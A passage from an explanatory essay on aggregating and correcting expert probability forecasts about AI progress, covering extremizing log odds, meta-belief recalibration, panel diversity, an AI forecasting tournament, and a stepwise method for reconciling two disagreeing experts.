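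Baron and colleagues' other reason, which applies to medians too, is that each forecaster knows they lack some of the evidence and sensibly stays closer to 50 per cent, but the group as a whole has more evidence than any member. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Someone who has seen it land heads once should give a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. If two people saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be two-thirds, but if they saw different flips and both came up heads, it should be three-quarters. AI experts who read the same papers are more like the first pair, while an academic and an engineer who has used an unreleased model are more like the second.

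Baron and colleagues multiply the log odds of the average forecast by a constant to allow for the forecasters' separate evidence. A constant of 2.5 changes 70 per cent to 89 per cent and 20 per cent to 3 per cent. If the panel's 20 per cent was too low because of a shared bias, this method makes the error worse.

Peker and Wilkening (2024) try to solve this in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs* by moving the average away from the forecasters' shared starting belief instead of away from 50 per cent. Suppose the panel's members all started at 10 per cent, and their separate evidence raised the average to 20. Multiplying that rise in log odds by 2.5 brings the average to about 46 per cent. To find the starting point, Peker and Wilkening ask each forecaster for a forecast and a guess at the average of the others' forecasts. Private evidence moves people's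 own forecasts more than their guesses about others, so the two should be equal for someone who has no private evidence and is still at the starting point.

The method generally improved accuracy on questions about general knowledge, sports and art prices. It would not correct the error if all the panel's members misread the evidence in the same direction. It could also change an average of 20 per cent to 3 or 46 per cent, depending on the panel's starting point, so a reader who doesn't know the starting point should not adjust the average.

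A panel is more useful if its members have different knowledge and interests, because the effects of motives they don't share may partly cancel out. Adding members who know little can make the panel's forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs scored 0.26 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

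AI forecasters might still be worth including. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well they do on less traditional ones. AI forecasters have no careers to protect, but they are trained on human writing and might pick up the experts' bias from it.

### When two experts disagree

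Suppose a professor tells an official that AI has a 20 per cent chance of doing a certain job as well as people by 2030, and a company engineer says 60 per cent. The official, or a journalist in the same position, could proceed as follows:

1. Check that both experts mean the same job, the same standard and the same date.
2. Ask what evidence each of them relies on. The engineer may have seen results that the professor hasn't.
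3. Look for past scores on similar questions, either their own or those of people in similar positions. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best guide. If there are none, don't shift either forecast, however obvious the motive seems.
4. Count closely related results as roughly one, shrink the estimated shifts, and correct both experts. A shift of 0.35 raises the professor's forecast to 26 per cent. If company staff had erred high by 0.2, the engineer's would fall to 55 per cent.
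5. Ask several other well-informed people with different employers and interests, and take the median. If only two forecasts are available, average their log odds. In this example the average is 38 per cent before the corrections and 40 per cent after them. Adding 0.7 three times to the professor's forecast and leaving the engineer's alone would have given 64.
6. Publish the original forecasts next to the corrected ones, with the reason for each shift. If the right decision would be different at 26 and 55 per cent, look for a plan that can change as new results come in.
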